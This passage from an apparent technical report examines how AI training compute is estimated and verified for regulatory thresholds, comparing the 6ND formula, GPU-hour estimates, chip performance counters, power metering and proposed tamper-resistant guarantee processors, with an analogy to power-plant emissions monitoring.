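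GPU-hours do not show which activity used them. When two programs share a chip, current tools cannot divide its utilisation between them. If a law excludes one of the activities, the developer has to run it on separate chips or use an architecture-based estimate instead.

A developer's GPU-hours also exclude computation on other companies' chips. If a developer pays for another company's model to write training text, that computation runs on the other company's chips and does not appear in the developer's logs.

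### Model and hardware FLOP utilisation

Engineers use the word utilisation for two different ratios:

model FLOP utilisation = operations the model needs per second ÷ (chips × peak speed)

hardware FLOP utilisation = operations the chips execute per second ÷ (chips × peak speed)

The two ratios are equal if the chips execute only the operations that the model needs. They often differ because developers repeat some operations to save memory.

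During the forward pass, each layer of the model produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass needs. For a large model, storing them all can take more memory than the chips have. The software can instead discard most of the activations and recompute them when the backward pass reaches them. Engineers call this activation recomputation, or activation checkpointing.

With full recomputation, the software in effect runs the whole forward pass twice. The operations per parameter for each token are then:

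2 (forward) + 2 (repeated forward) + 4 (backward) = 8

The chips therefore execute about 8ND operations for training that requires 6ND. If they run at 40 per cent of peak speed, hardware FLOP utilisation is 40 per cent, but model FLOP utilisation is only 30 per cent. If the software recomputes the activations of only half the layers, the chips execute about 7ND operations.

If 6ND is 9 × 10^24, full recomputation raises the executed operations to 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission says that developers need not count recomputation, so the reportable compute is still 9 × 10^24, below the European threshold. A developer that used hardware FLOP utilisation in the formula would overstate its compute by a third and wrongly conclude that it had crossed the threshold.

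Utilisation also changes within a single run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports model FLOP utilisation for three set-ups that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B:

| H100s | Tokens in each passage | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Model FLOP utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

Between the first two rows, Meta doubled the number of chips but kept the same number of tokens per batch. Each group of chips had less work at a time, so total speed rose by only 86 per cent. Meta's engineers also trained on the shorter passages without recomputation, partly by clearing data from memory as soon as it was no longer needed. For that part of the run, the two kinds of utilisation should be nearly the same.

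### Llama 3.1 405B and the circular calculation

In the second set-up, the 16,384 chips together did about 6.55 × 10^18 useful operations per second. At that rate, the 3.79 × 10^25 operations that 6ND gives for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 67 days, or 26.3 million GPU-hours. Putting those 67 days (5.78 million seconds) into the GPU-time formula gives:

16,384 × 5.78 million × 989 trillion × 0.41 = 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP

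The result is about 1 per cent above 6ND, and rounding in the published figures explains the difference. This agreement shows only that Meta's figures for speed, peak speed and utilisation are consistent with one another. It does not independently confirm the 6ND estimate, because the running time came from 6ND.

Using the hours from a developer's logs makes the test better, but part of the agreement is still built in. Developers usually cannot observe model FLOP utilisation directly. They measure how many tokens the cluster processes per second and multiply by the operations that each token needs. If they use 6N for those operations:

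utilisation = 6N × tokens per second ÷ (chips × peak speed)

Substituting this into the GPU-time formula gives:

chips × time × peak speed × 6N × tokens per second ÷ (chips × peak speed)

= 6N × tokens per second × time

= 6ND

The number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, and tokens per second multiplied by time is the number of tokens, so the GPU-time estimate is the same calculation as the architecture-based estimate. Agreement between the two is therefore not evidence that both are right, just as a match between a coal plant's stack monitor and its fuel records is not evidence if the operator adjusted the monitor to fit the records.

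A more detailed count of operations doesn't remove the circularity, because the GPU-time formula returns whatever count the developer used to work out utilisation. Meta probably included attention in its count, because attention adds 67 per cent on passages that long. If the 38 per cent in the table had left it out, the chips would have been achieving about 63 per cent, above the usual range. With attention included, the formula would reproduce the detailed count of about 4.07 × 10^25 instead of 6ND.

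The comparison can still expose some mistakes. Suppose a developer reports 10 trillion tokens, but its measured speed and running time imply 15 trillion. The GPU-time estimate will be 50 per cent higher than 6ND, and a regulator will have good reason to ask about the other 5 trillion. Breakdowns can also produce a gap if the developer measures utilisation only while the cluster is working but counts the lost hours as well. For Llama 3.1 405B, if the logs showed 30 million GPU-hours at 41 per cent utilisation, the estimate would be 4.38 × 10^25 FLOP, or 16 per cent above 6ND.

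An error in the parameter count, N, is much harder to find. If a developer understates N by a quarter, it also understates utilisation by a quarter, so both compute estimates fall by the same proportion. The comparison also doesn't reveal a phase of reinforcement learning that the developer has left out of both the token count and the GPU hours.

Circularity also weakens one argument that Erben and colleagues make for using both methods. They expect GPU-time estimates to capture all computation and so provide an upper bound on the architecture-based figure. But they define utilisation as model FLOP utilisation, which leaves out recomputation and any other operation missing from the developer's count. The estimate would capture all computation only if the developer used hardware FLOP utilisation, measured independently, for instance with counters on the chips.

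An outsider can avoid the circularity by supplying some of the inputs. If a developer declares 8,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation but the cloud company's bills show 16,000 chips, the outsider's estimate will be twice the developer's. An outsider can also assume a typical utilisation, which makes the estimate independent of N but gives it the wide range described earlier.

### The comparison of 23 models

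Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published the necessary details. The estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A line fitted to the pairs of estimates accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation (R-squared = 0.897).

For some models, the two methods' estimates differ by much more than the average. Erben and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the methods differ by no more than a factor of two, but that does not fit their own figures if each ratio is the higher estimate divided by the lower. Ratios between 1 and 2 with an average of 1.4 would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so a standard deviation of 0.68 means that at least one model had a ratio above 2. For example, 21 models with a ratio of 1.2 and two with a ratio of 3.5 would give an average of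 1.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.65.

The same method's estimate might instead always be the numerator, so that some ratios are below 1. All of the ratios could then lie between 0.5 and 2, but most would have to be near 0.5 or 2. On either reading, a regulator cannot assume that the two estimates for a model will be within 40 per cent of each other.

The high R-squared does not change this, because the wide range of sizes hides the errors, as it did in the logarithm test of power-plant data. Training compute varies by several powers of ten between models, so even a rough method can tell a very large run from a small one. On a logarithmic scale, an R-squared of 0.897 leaves 10.3 per cent of the variance unexplained:

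√0.103 = 0.32

A typical model's distance from the line is therefore 0.32 times the spread of the whole group. If the models' compute has a standard deviation of one power of ten, a typical model is off the line by a factor of 10^0.32, or about 2.1. On a linear scale, the few largest models would largely determine the fit, and the line could be wrong by a factor of ten for a small model with almost no effect on R-squared.

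R-squared is also unaffected by a constant bias. If one method always gave exactly twice the other's result, all the points would lie on a straight line and R-squared would be 1.

Some of the agreement may also be circular, because the two estimates share most of their inputs for any of the 23 models whose developer calculated utilisation from the parameters and token throughput. The comparison is more independent but less precise for models where someone had to guess utilisation.

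### Averaging the two estimates

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is √1.4 ≈ 1.18 times the lower one.

They call this "more conservative", but for a safety threshold the conservative choice is the one less likely to miss a model that has crossed it. The geometric mean is always below the higher estimate, so it is more likely to miss such a model. The table shows an example in which a developer's two estimates are 8.0 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, which differ by the average factor of 1.4.

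| Figure used | FLOP | Above the European threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate | 8.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Harmonic mean | 9.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Geometric mean | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Ordinary average | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Higher estimate | 1.12 × 10^25 | Yes |

The annex to the same report recommends the harmonic mean, which is never higher than the geometric mean and so is slightly less conservative even than that. The inconsistency hardly matters when the estimates are this close, but if they differed by a factor of four, the geometric mean would be 2 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean 1.6 times.

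Averaging the two estimates improves accuracy when their errors are independent and similar in size, but does harm when one estimate is much better than the other. If the architecture-based estimate is exactly right and the GPU-time estimate is 40 per cent too high because someone guessed the utilisation, the geometric mean is 18 per cent too high, and the regulator would have done better to ignore the GPU-time figure.

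A developer could also use the average to avoid regulation. Suppose a run took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and both methods give that figure when utilisation is 40 per cent. If the developer claims that utilisation was only 25 per cent, its GPU-time estimate falls to 7.5 × 10^24 and the geometric mean falls to 9.5 × 10^24. This puts the model below the European threshold, even though the architecture-based estimate is correct and above it. Utilisation is the hardest input for outsiders to check, so a developer might be tempted to understate it.

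Erben and colleagues also use the figure of 1.18 to justify a reporting exemption. They round it up to a margin of 20 per cent and suggest that developers need not track techniques in detail if these together take less than 20 per cent of training compute. But 1.18 applies only to a model with the average ratio. For a model one standard deviation above it, with a ratio of 2.08, the geometric mean is 44 per cent above the lower estimate. The 1.18 figure also measures only how far the mean lies from the two estimates, not how far any of the three lies from the true value.

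Their other use for the two figures, checking one against the other, is more promising. A large gap gives the regulator a reason to ask questions, and averaging the figures would hide it. However, their example of an implausible gap is a factor of more than ten, which is far too lenient. A developer could declare 9 × 10^24 by one method and 8 × 10^25 by the other without arousing suspicion.

### The Commission's Model H

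The Commission's guidelines include an example of how badly an assumed utilisation can fail. They describe Model H only as a language model with 1 billion parameters whose developer trained it for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. The Commission assumed 50 per cent utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.50 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The guidelines give the result as 6.5 × 10^23.

The Commission does not name Model H, but it is very likely Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that Meta released in September 2024. The model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists the same 370,000 hours on the same type of chip and gives the model's size as 1.23 billion parameters.

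According to the card, Meta trained the model on up to 9 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives:

6 × 1.23 billion × 9 trillion = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a tenth of the Commission's figure. The gap affects the model's legal status, because the Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a language-generating model is general-purpose under the AI Act. The GPU-time estimate puts Model H well above that threshold, while 6ND puts it below.

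The card also covers a larger model, Llama 3.2 3B, which allows a second comparison.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.23 billion | 3.21 billion |
| H100-hours | 370,000 | 460,000 |
| GPU-time estimate at 50% utilisation | 6.6 × 10^23 | 8.2 × 10^23 |
| 6ND for 9 trillion tokens | 6.6 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Utilisation at which the two agree | 5% | 11% |

Both utilisation figures in the last row are far below the usual 20 to 60 per cent. Either the chips ran very inefficiently or they did a lot of work that 6ND leaves out.

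Attention explains only part of the gap. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. If Meta used long passages for 5 per cent of the training, as it did for the 405B model, attention would add about 38 per cent to 6ND. That would raise the total to about 9.2 × 10^22, still a seventh of the Commission's figure. The gap could be wider, since 9 trillion is the upper limit for the token count.

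Meta also made these models in an unusual way. It pruned a larger model by removing parameters, then used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of larger ones, in this case Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Running both on all 9 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which could easily account for the gap. But Meta lists 86,000 GPU-hours for generating these predictions separately from the training hours, so this work does not seem to be in the 370,000 hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 86,000 hours would provide only about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so Meta probably ran the larger models on a small part of the data.

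Comparing the two models is more informative. The 3B model has 2.6 times as many parameters as the 1B model but took only 24 per cent more GPU-hours. Its 6ND figure is about 1.07 × 10^23 higher, and it used 90,000 more hours. Doing the extra computation in those hours would require 33 per cent utilisation, which is quite normal. At that rate, the 1B model's 6ND figure would account for only about 56,000 of its hours, leaving roughly 314,000 hours unexplained for each model.

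This suggests that most of the GPU-hours went on something that hardly depended on the model's size. The chips may have spent much of the time waiting for data, such as the larger models' predictions. The hours may also include later training or failed attempts. Two models are too few to be sure, and the calculation assumes that both used the same number of tokens. But 50 per cent utilisation is very hard to reconcile with either row of hours, so the Commission's estimate for Model H is probably several times higher than the number of operations those chips performed.

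The pruning, on the other hand, could make the count too low, because the Commission wants the cumulative total to include the compute used to train any existing parameters a developer builds on. If Meta pruned the 1B model from Llama 3.1 8B, which it trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the inherited compute would be about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than the Commission's estimate for Model H, and neither the 370,000 GPU-hours nor the 6ND figure includes it.

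The 50 per cent assumption also matters for Model B, the image model among the Commission's examples. Its developer reported 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, which gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation and the Commission's rounded peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second. Any utilisation below 46 per cent would put the model under the 10^23 threshold. Meta achieved 38 to 43 per cent on Llama 3.1 405B after extensive tuning.

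## Metering operations and power at the hardware

GPU-time estimates are uncertain mainly because they depend on the chips' utilisation, which someone has to assume or work out from the model's design. Counters on the chips can supply a figure without either step, and electricity meters can provide a rougher check. Engineers have also proposed secure meters that would sign a record of the operations used to train each model, but these still need years of development.

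### What the counters in current GPUs record

A performance counter is a small circuit that counts how often a particular event happens on the chip, such as the execution of an instruction. Engineers use these counters to find out why a program runs slowly. For AI training, the most useful counters cover the tensor cores, which multiply matrices, because these units do nearly all the operations in a large language model.

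NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for a tool that monitors GPUs in data centres, defines tensor activity as the share of clock cycles in which a GPU's tensor units were active. The tool reports an average once a second by default, and at most ten times a second. A reading of 20 per cent may mean that a fifth of the units worked all the time, or that all of them worked a fifth of the time. The difference matters to an engineer looking for a bottleneck, but the number of operations is the same in both cases.

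Tensor activity can be converted to operations with a short formula:

FLOP = tensor activity × operations per cycle × clock speed × time

When fully active, an A100 executes about 221,000 16-bit operations per cycle. At its top clock speed of 1.41 billion cycles per second, this gives the official peak of 312 trillion operations per second.

The clock speed matters because GPUs often slow down to limit heat and power. In NVIDIA's own example, a test program on an A100 reached about 253 trillion operations per second at 93 per cent tensor activity. But 93 per cent of the peak speed is 290 trillion, which is 15 per cent too high. A slower clock would explain the gap. At 1.23 billion cycles per second:

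0.93 × 221,000 × 1.23 billion = 253 trillion operations per second

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines tensor activity with clock speed to estimate utilisation. The researchers tested this measure on individual kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, and on production workloads. The measure requires no changes to the training software.

The result is a share of peak speed, so an analyst still needs to know the number format to calculate total FLOP. If the chips spend half of their active cycles on 8-bit numbers, which they process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, an analyst who assumes 16-bit numbers throughout will get a total that is a third too low.

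This method avoids the circularity of many GPU-time estimates, which depend on 6ND. Suppose 10,000 H100s train for 60 days with 45 per cent tensor activity, at 90 per cent of the clock speed used to calculate their official peak. Their utilisation is 40.5 per cent, and they execute about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The calculation does not use the parameter or token count, so it could reveal an error in either. The total includes recomputation, which the developer would have to subtract under the European rules.

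### Detailed counts and continuous monitoring

Counting instructions gives a more direct total. Much of the arithmetic in AI consists of fused multiply-adds, single instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Each counts as two operations:

FLOP = 2 × fused multiply-adds + multiplications + additions

*Pagoda* (2025), a study of AI on small devices, used this formula to check operation counts calculated from the models' designs. The devices could not record everything the researchers needed, so they ran the same models on a desktop GPU and counted the instructions for 20 batches of data. Each tensor instruction does many multiply-adds at once, so they multiplied the count of these instructions by 2,048, a factor specific to that generation of chip. Using the same factor for a chip whose instructions each did twice as much would give half the true tensor total.

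Counting operations in detail used to be slow. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported in *HPC AI500* that NVIDIA's profiler at the time made programs run hundreds of times slower. Even a 100-fold slowdown would stretch a 60-day training run to more than 16 years. They therefore counted the operations for a sample of images and scaled up the result.

A calculated figure can reveal a mistake in a measured one. In their published figures for ResNet-50, an image classifier, the total for the sample works out at 225 billion operations per image, but the same table gives 23 billion. Calculation from the model's design suggests that training should take about 25 billion operations per image, so the total probably has a misplaced decimal point.

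Engineers still take samples when they want detailed counts. *Chopper* (2025) used the counters in AMD's GPUs to study language-model training, sampling the last 10 of 20 training steps and treating the first 10 as a warm-up. Ten steps are enough to study efficiency because each step does much the same work. To get the compute for a whole run, however, someone would have to multiply the count per step by the number of steps, which comes from the developer's own log.

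Continuous monitoring can cover the whole run, and NVIDIA describes its overhead as low. But the record can have gaps, because engineers must pause the monitoring tool before they use a detailed profiler, and the tool then reports blank values for every GPU in the machine. If they paused it for 3 days of a 60-day run, the regulator would need a rule for estimating the missing 5 per cent. Some chips also cannot run all their counters at once, so the software switches between them and estimates each value from samples.

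Data centres can already collect this information across many machines. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a service that gathers tensor activity, clock speed, power and energy use from each enrolled GPU, along with its serial number. The service is meant for operational tasks such as finding faults and planning capacity. The listed data do not include total operations, but these can be estimated from tensor activity and clock speed if the number format is known. A cooperative developer could therefore produce a metered estimate with existing hardware.

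### Estimating operations from electricity

Data centres meter their electricity because they have to pay for it. To convert the energy to operations, an analyst needs two more numbers:

FLOP = energy × share used by GPUs × operations per joule

Suppose a data centre draws an average of 10 megawatts during a 60-day training run. It would use 14,400 megawatt-hours, or 5.18 × 10^13 joules. Some of this energy goes to cooling, networking and ordinary processors. The table shows the result for three illustrative sets of assumptions.

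| Assumptions | Share used by GPUs | Operations per joule | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 4.0 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Middle | 60% | 6.6 × 10^11 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| High | 70% | 8.0 × 10^11 | 2.9 × 10^25 |

The middle row matches 10,000 H100s that draw 600 watts each and achieve 40 per cent utilisation. At the same power, the low and high figures for operations per joule correspond to utilisation of about 25 and 50 per cent. The conversion therefore has the same uncertainty about utilisation as a GPU-time estimate. Chips also do more operations per joule with 8-bit numbers, which could make the true total higher than any in the table.

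All three results are above the European threshold and below the American ones, so even this rough estimate would show which thresholds the model had crossed, if the assumptions held. If the electricity use were half as large, the estimates would range from 5.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25, and the regulator could not tell whether the model had crossed the European threshold.

Electricity data have an advantage over GPU-hours because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. For the Commission's Model H, a power record might have shown whether the chips were idle for most of their 370,000 hours.

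A meter for the whole building can also help a regulator find large training runs. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an earlier language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The data centre in the example above uses 67 times as much. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for such coarse detection, but it cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. He found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms.

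### The accuracy of power sensors

GPUs have their own power sensors, so an analyst does not have to guess their share of the building's electricity. NVIDIA's service collects the total energy each GPU has used since its driver, the software that controls it, was last loaded. To cover a long run, an operator would have to save the total before each restart.

These sensors are slow. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), manufacturers' software typically returns only average values. NVIDIA added instantaneous readings in a 2023 update, but the readings still update only about ten times a second. Researchers who study short GPU programs have had to run them for several orders of magnitude longer to get enough readings.

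Slow readings are less of a problem for a 60-day training run, which produces about 52 million of them per chip. With that many readings, the main concern is bias. A badly calibrated sensor could cause it, and so could readings that kept falling in the same part of each training step, such as when the chips were exchanging results.

*Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) reports tests of the built-in power sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, including comparisons with an external power meter, and proposes a standard procedure for using the sensors. A regulator that relied on energy data would need similar tests for each type of chip. Still, a sensor error of a few per cent matters much less than a factor of two in operations per joule.

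### A guarantee processor beside the chip

Engineers designed today's hardware counters for debugging, and whoever administers a machine controls them. A developer could tamper with the record to misreport its compute, so regulators that cannot rely on the developer's cooperation need a more secure meter.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a guarantee processor beside the AI chip and a secure enclosure to protect the hardware. The processor would monitor the chip's work and sign records of it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone could then check that a record came from that processor and that nobody had changed it. To verify past training, the enclosure only has to show whether someone has opened it, much like the seal on a household electricity meter.

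In the design they favour for more robust checks, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor before reaching the AI chip. One way to build this is to modify the network card, which connects each server to the rest of the cluster. Other companies could supply such a card without redesigning the GPU, although the data centre's operator would have to help install it.

The guarantee processor could count operations from the performance counters, from the instructions sent to the chip or, more roughly, from power use. It could also repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to check one of the 192 processing units on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU, so it would need about 0.5 per cent of that chip's computing power.

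A signature protects the record but does not make the reading accurate. A wrong assumption about the number format would distort a signed total as much as an unsigned one.

### Adding up operations without double counting

The chips in a cluster pass results back and forth, so adding up their reported totals can count the same work twice. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

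They avoid this by giving each chip a separate entry in a shared log:

1. Before the run, the operator switches each chip off and on to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor starts a new session with the count at zero.
2. The guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations.
3. When the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For a chip already in the log, it keeps the higher count.

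In the example, B returns a log with 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. The processor at A already has its own 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000. If A performed another 500 operations in the meantime, its processor would keep the higher count of 2,500 for A, and the total would be 3,500.

When the finished model leaves the cluster, a guarantee processor can sign the log. If another cluster later continues the training, the session numbers show which operations the log already includes.

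Data from outside the cluster need a separate log entry, because another model may have generated them. The guarantee processor would record their size and a hash, a short code that identifies the exact data. An auditor who had examined the same data could then confirm where they came from. If the other model ran on chips with the same kind of meter, its log could be supplied with the data, and the total could include the operations and energy used to generate them.

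Each chip's entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes of data that chips usually exchange, but the relative delay depends on the size of each message. A network card that carries 100 gigabytes per second takes 0.3 milliseconds to send the log. This adds 3 per cent to the time for a one-gigabyte message, but makes a ten-megabyte message take four times as long. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some chips could combine a group's counts into a summary, which would shorten the log.

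The log covers work that *could* have influenced the model, which may be more than the law counts. If a chip is used to answer customers' questions for a week and then to train a model, without restarting in between, the log includes that week's operations. Petrie and Aarne note that the log could also miss relevant work, such as failed attempts at writing synthetic text, if a chip never sends the results to another chip. But if the same chip later sends a successful attempt, its count will include the earlier failures.

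### Operations and their purpose

A counter records that a chip multiplied two matrices, but not whether it did so to train a model, test it or answer customers' questions, because all three rely on the same kind of calculation. Suppose a cluster's counters show 2.0 × 10^25 operations, and the developer says that 1.2 × 10^25 were for training, 0.4 × 10^25 for recomputation and 0.4 × 10^25 for serving customers. The counters support the total, but a regulator needs other evidence for the breakdown, and only the training operations are reportable in Europe.

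Software can sometimes recognise training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But if large training runs are rare, that accuracy still produces many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 jobs in a data centre are large training runs, and the classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of those runs and 95 per cent of the other jobs. It finds 19 of the 20 runs but also flags 49 other jobs, so most of the jobs it flags are false alarms.

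For stronger evidence, the developer could declare each operation and the data it used, and the guarantee processor could check those claims. The resulting record, which Petrie and Aarne call a compute graph, would show which operations led to a particular model. They estimate that each chip might produce 10 kilobytes of records per second, based on ten kernels a second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce 1 gigabyte per second, or about 5.2 million gigabytes over 60 days, so the processors would have to analyse the records in parts and pass on summaries.

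Even with a complete compute graph, a regulator would still have to decide which operations should count under the law. For example, the graph could show which operations generated discarded answers during reinforcement learning, but not whether they should be included in the total.

### How close secure meters are to use

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", his second-lowest readiness level, which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Barnett and colleagues, whom he cites, also rated on-chip mechanisms low because they found no functional prototypes.

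Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype of their system that takes detailed power measurements from outside the chip. This addresses part of the problem, but estimating the number of operations from power readings still requires a conversion factor. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of computing workloads and tamper-resistant hardware among the field's unsolved problems.

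The cost of the circuits is probably not the main obstacle. Ansari describes one design that would spread 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Each block would hold an allowance of computation that falls as the chip works. The blocks would provide many backups, but each would be physically exposed. A single guarantee processor would be easier to enclose, but it would create a single point of failure.

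Development and replacement take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. If the companies started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without it in the most advanced AI development. They allow 1 to 4 years to change the designs and, based on data from Epoch AI, 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of use. The two estimates are similar, but Onni Aarne contributed to both, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

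Adding the hardware to existing machines could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take 2 to 4 years if integration is simple, and they suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million for an outside development project. Their labour estimates for its four parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts into a working system. They also wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which their estimate of 2 to 4 years allowed only if work began immediately and went well.

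Signed software records could be available sooner. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing systems that use security keys in existing processors to sign a record of the software and data used in training. In April 2025, NVIDIA's early version of the protection these systems need worked only within a single server, but the largest training runs use thousands of servers. Petrie and Aarne think such records may be secure enough for domestic regulation but probably not secure against a sophisticated opponent with full physical access to the machines.

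Ansari proposes a similar division for the hardware. He would adapt existing counters for domestic rules where companies cooperate, and reserve enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. The counters are much closer to use because they mainly require agreed conversion factors, tests for bias and rules for missing data.

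## Which compute method does the job of which emissions method

The 6ND rule and the GPU-time estimate are both calculations, and only a meter on the chips resembles a CEMS. This pairing is an interpretation, not an established classification. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) treats AI computation much like emissions by proposing tradable allowances for the computation that companies use to serve customers, but it leaves out training and describes no way to meter the operations.

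### The methods term by term

| At a power plant | In AI training |
|---|---|
| Tonnes of coal × CO2 per tonne | Tokens × operations per token (6ND) |
| Tonnes of mixed waste × CO2 per tonne | GPU-hours × operations per GPU-hour |
| Carbon delivered − carbon in products and ash | Operations the chips could have done − operations verified as other work |
| CO2 concentration × gas flow × density | Tensor activity × clock speed × operations per cycle |

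In 6ND, the tokens (D) are the activity data and 6N is the factor. For Llama 3.1 405B, the factor is 6 × 405 billion, or 2.43 trillion operations per token. Including attention raises it to about 2.61 trillion, which is similar to replacing a default emission factor with a plant-specific one. This factor is easier to get right than coal's emission factor because an engineer can calculate it from the model's design without taking samples.

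In the GPU-time estimate, GPU-hours are the activity data and the factor is peak speed multiplied by utilisation. An H100 at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak executes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. But the factor varies threefold over the usual range of utilisation, so the GPU-time estimate is more like the fuel calculation for municipal waste than the one for coal.

No term in this method's formula is a count of operations, and the utilisation figure often comes from 6ND itself. The Commission's name for the method, the hardware-based approach, still makes it sound like a measurement, and Erben and colleagues write that it "measures compute directly".

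The peak speed can be wrong too. Bornstein and Bedi give the H100's 16-bit peak as 133.8 trillion operations per second, while the Commission uses 989 trillion. The lower figure is for the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units and the higher one is for its tensor cores, which perform most of the operations in training. With the same assumed utilisation, a developer that used the lower figure would report less than a seventh of the compute it would report using the higher one.

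*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a method that resembles the mass balance. The operator of a data centre shows that its chips were busy with permitted work, and verifiers re-run parts of that work to confirm it. They then compare the verified total with the amount of computing the chips could have done. If the difference is too small for a forbidden training run, the operator has shown that it complied.

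The subtraction is imprecise when the remainder is small, as when a chemical plant ships out most of its carbon in products. Suppose the chips could have executed 1.0 × 10^26 operations and the verified work is 9.5 × 10^25, give or take 10 per cent. The remainder is 5 × 10^24, but it could be as high as 1.45 × 10^25, enough to hide a run above the European threshold.

Hardware metering closely resembles a CEMS. A CEMS records the share of the stack gas that is carbon dioxide and the gas's flow rate, while a chip's counters record the share of cycles in which the tensor units worked and the clock rate. In both cases, multiplying the share by the rate and then by a constant gives a figure in the unit the regulator wants.

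The two methods differ, however, in which term is least reliable. In a stack it is the flow, while the density of carbon dioxide at a given temperature and pressure is well known. On a chip the clock speed is easy to read, and the least reliable term is the constant, operations per cycle, because it doubles when the software switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that an on-chip meter could record clock cycles, among other things. Recording only clock cycles would be like measuring gas flow without measuring concentration, because the clock keeps running when the tensor units are idle.

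### What the analogy gets right

The analogy is useful for predicting where each method will go wrong. Fuel calculations work well for coal but badly for mixed waste. Similarly, 6ND works well for pre-training on ordinary text but badly for reinforcement learning.

Calculations in both fields also omit anything missing from the formula, such as a boiler or a phase of training. A meter measures everything that passes through it, but a wrong constant biases every reading.

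The power-plant evidence is also a reason not to assume that a compute meter is more accurate than a calculation. In Quick's comparison of coal plants, the fuel records appeared more accurate than the stack monitors. A developer that pre-trains a standard model knows N and D almost exactly, so a new and poorly tested meter could easily be less accurate than 6ND for that phase.

### Carbon is conserved, but operations are not

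A furnace neither creates nor destroys carbon, so if the fuel records and the stack monitor give different carbon totals after allowing for what stays in the ash, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete.

No such law fixes the number of operations per token. Two developers could train the same model on the same tokens, and one could execute a third more operations because its software recomputes activations to save memory. Erben and colleagues note that drivers, compilers and the chip's instruction set can also affect the count. A measured count higher than 6ND may therefore not mean that either figure is wrong.

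*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run that an operator declares as 10^25 FLOP, although the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. Repeating the whole forward pass once adds only a third to the declared figure, so for a gap this large the chips would have to repeat some of the work more than once.

A meter reading far below 6ND is more suspicious. In ordinary training, every token passes through the active parameters, so the chips can't do much less than 6ND operations. If a developer calculates 1.0 × 10^25 and the meters read 6 × 10^24, either the developer has overstated N or D, or the meters missed some chips.

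An agreement could limit the gap between the operations a developer executes and the operations the model needs. One option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is to estimate executed operations from sensors outside the chips and cap the ratio of executed to needed operations. If the cap is 1.5 and the sensors show 1.8 × 10^25 executed operations for a training run, the run must have needed at least 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. The cap would, however, leave developers less freedom to save memory by repeating work.

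### Stacks stay in one place

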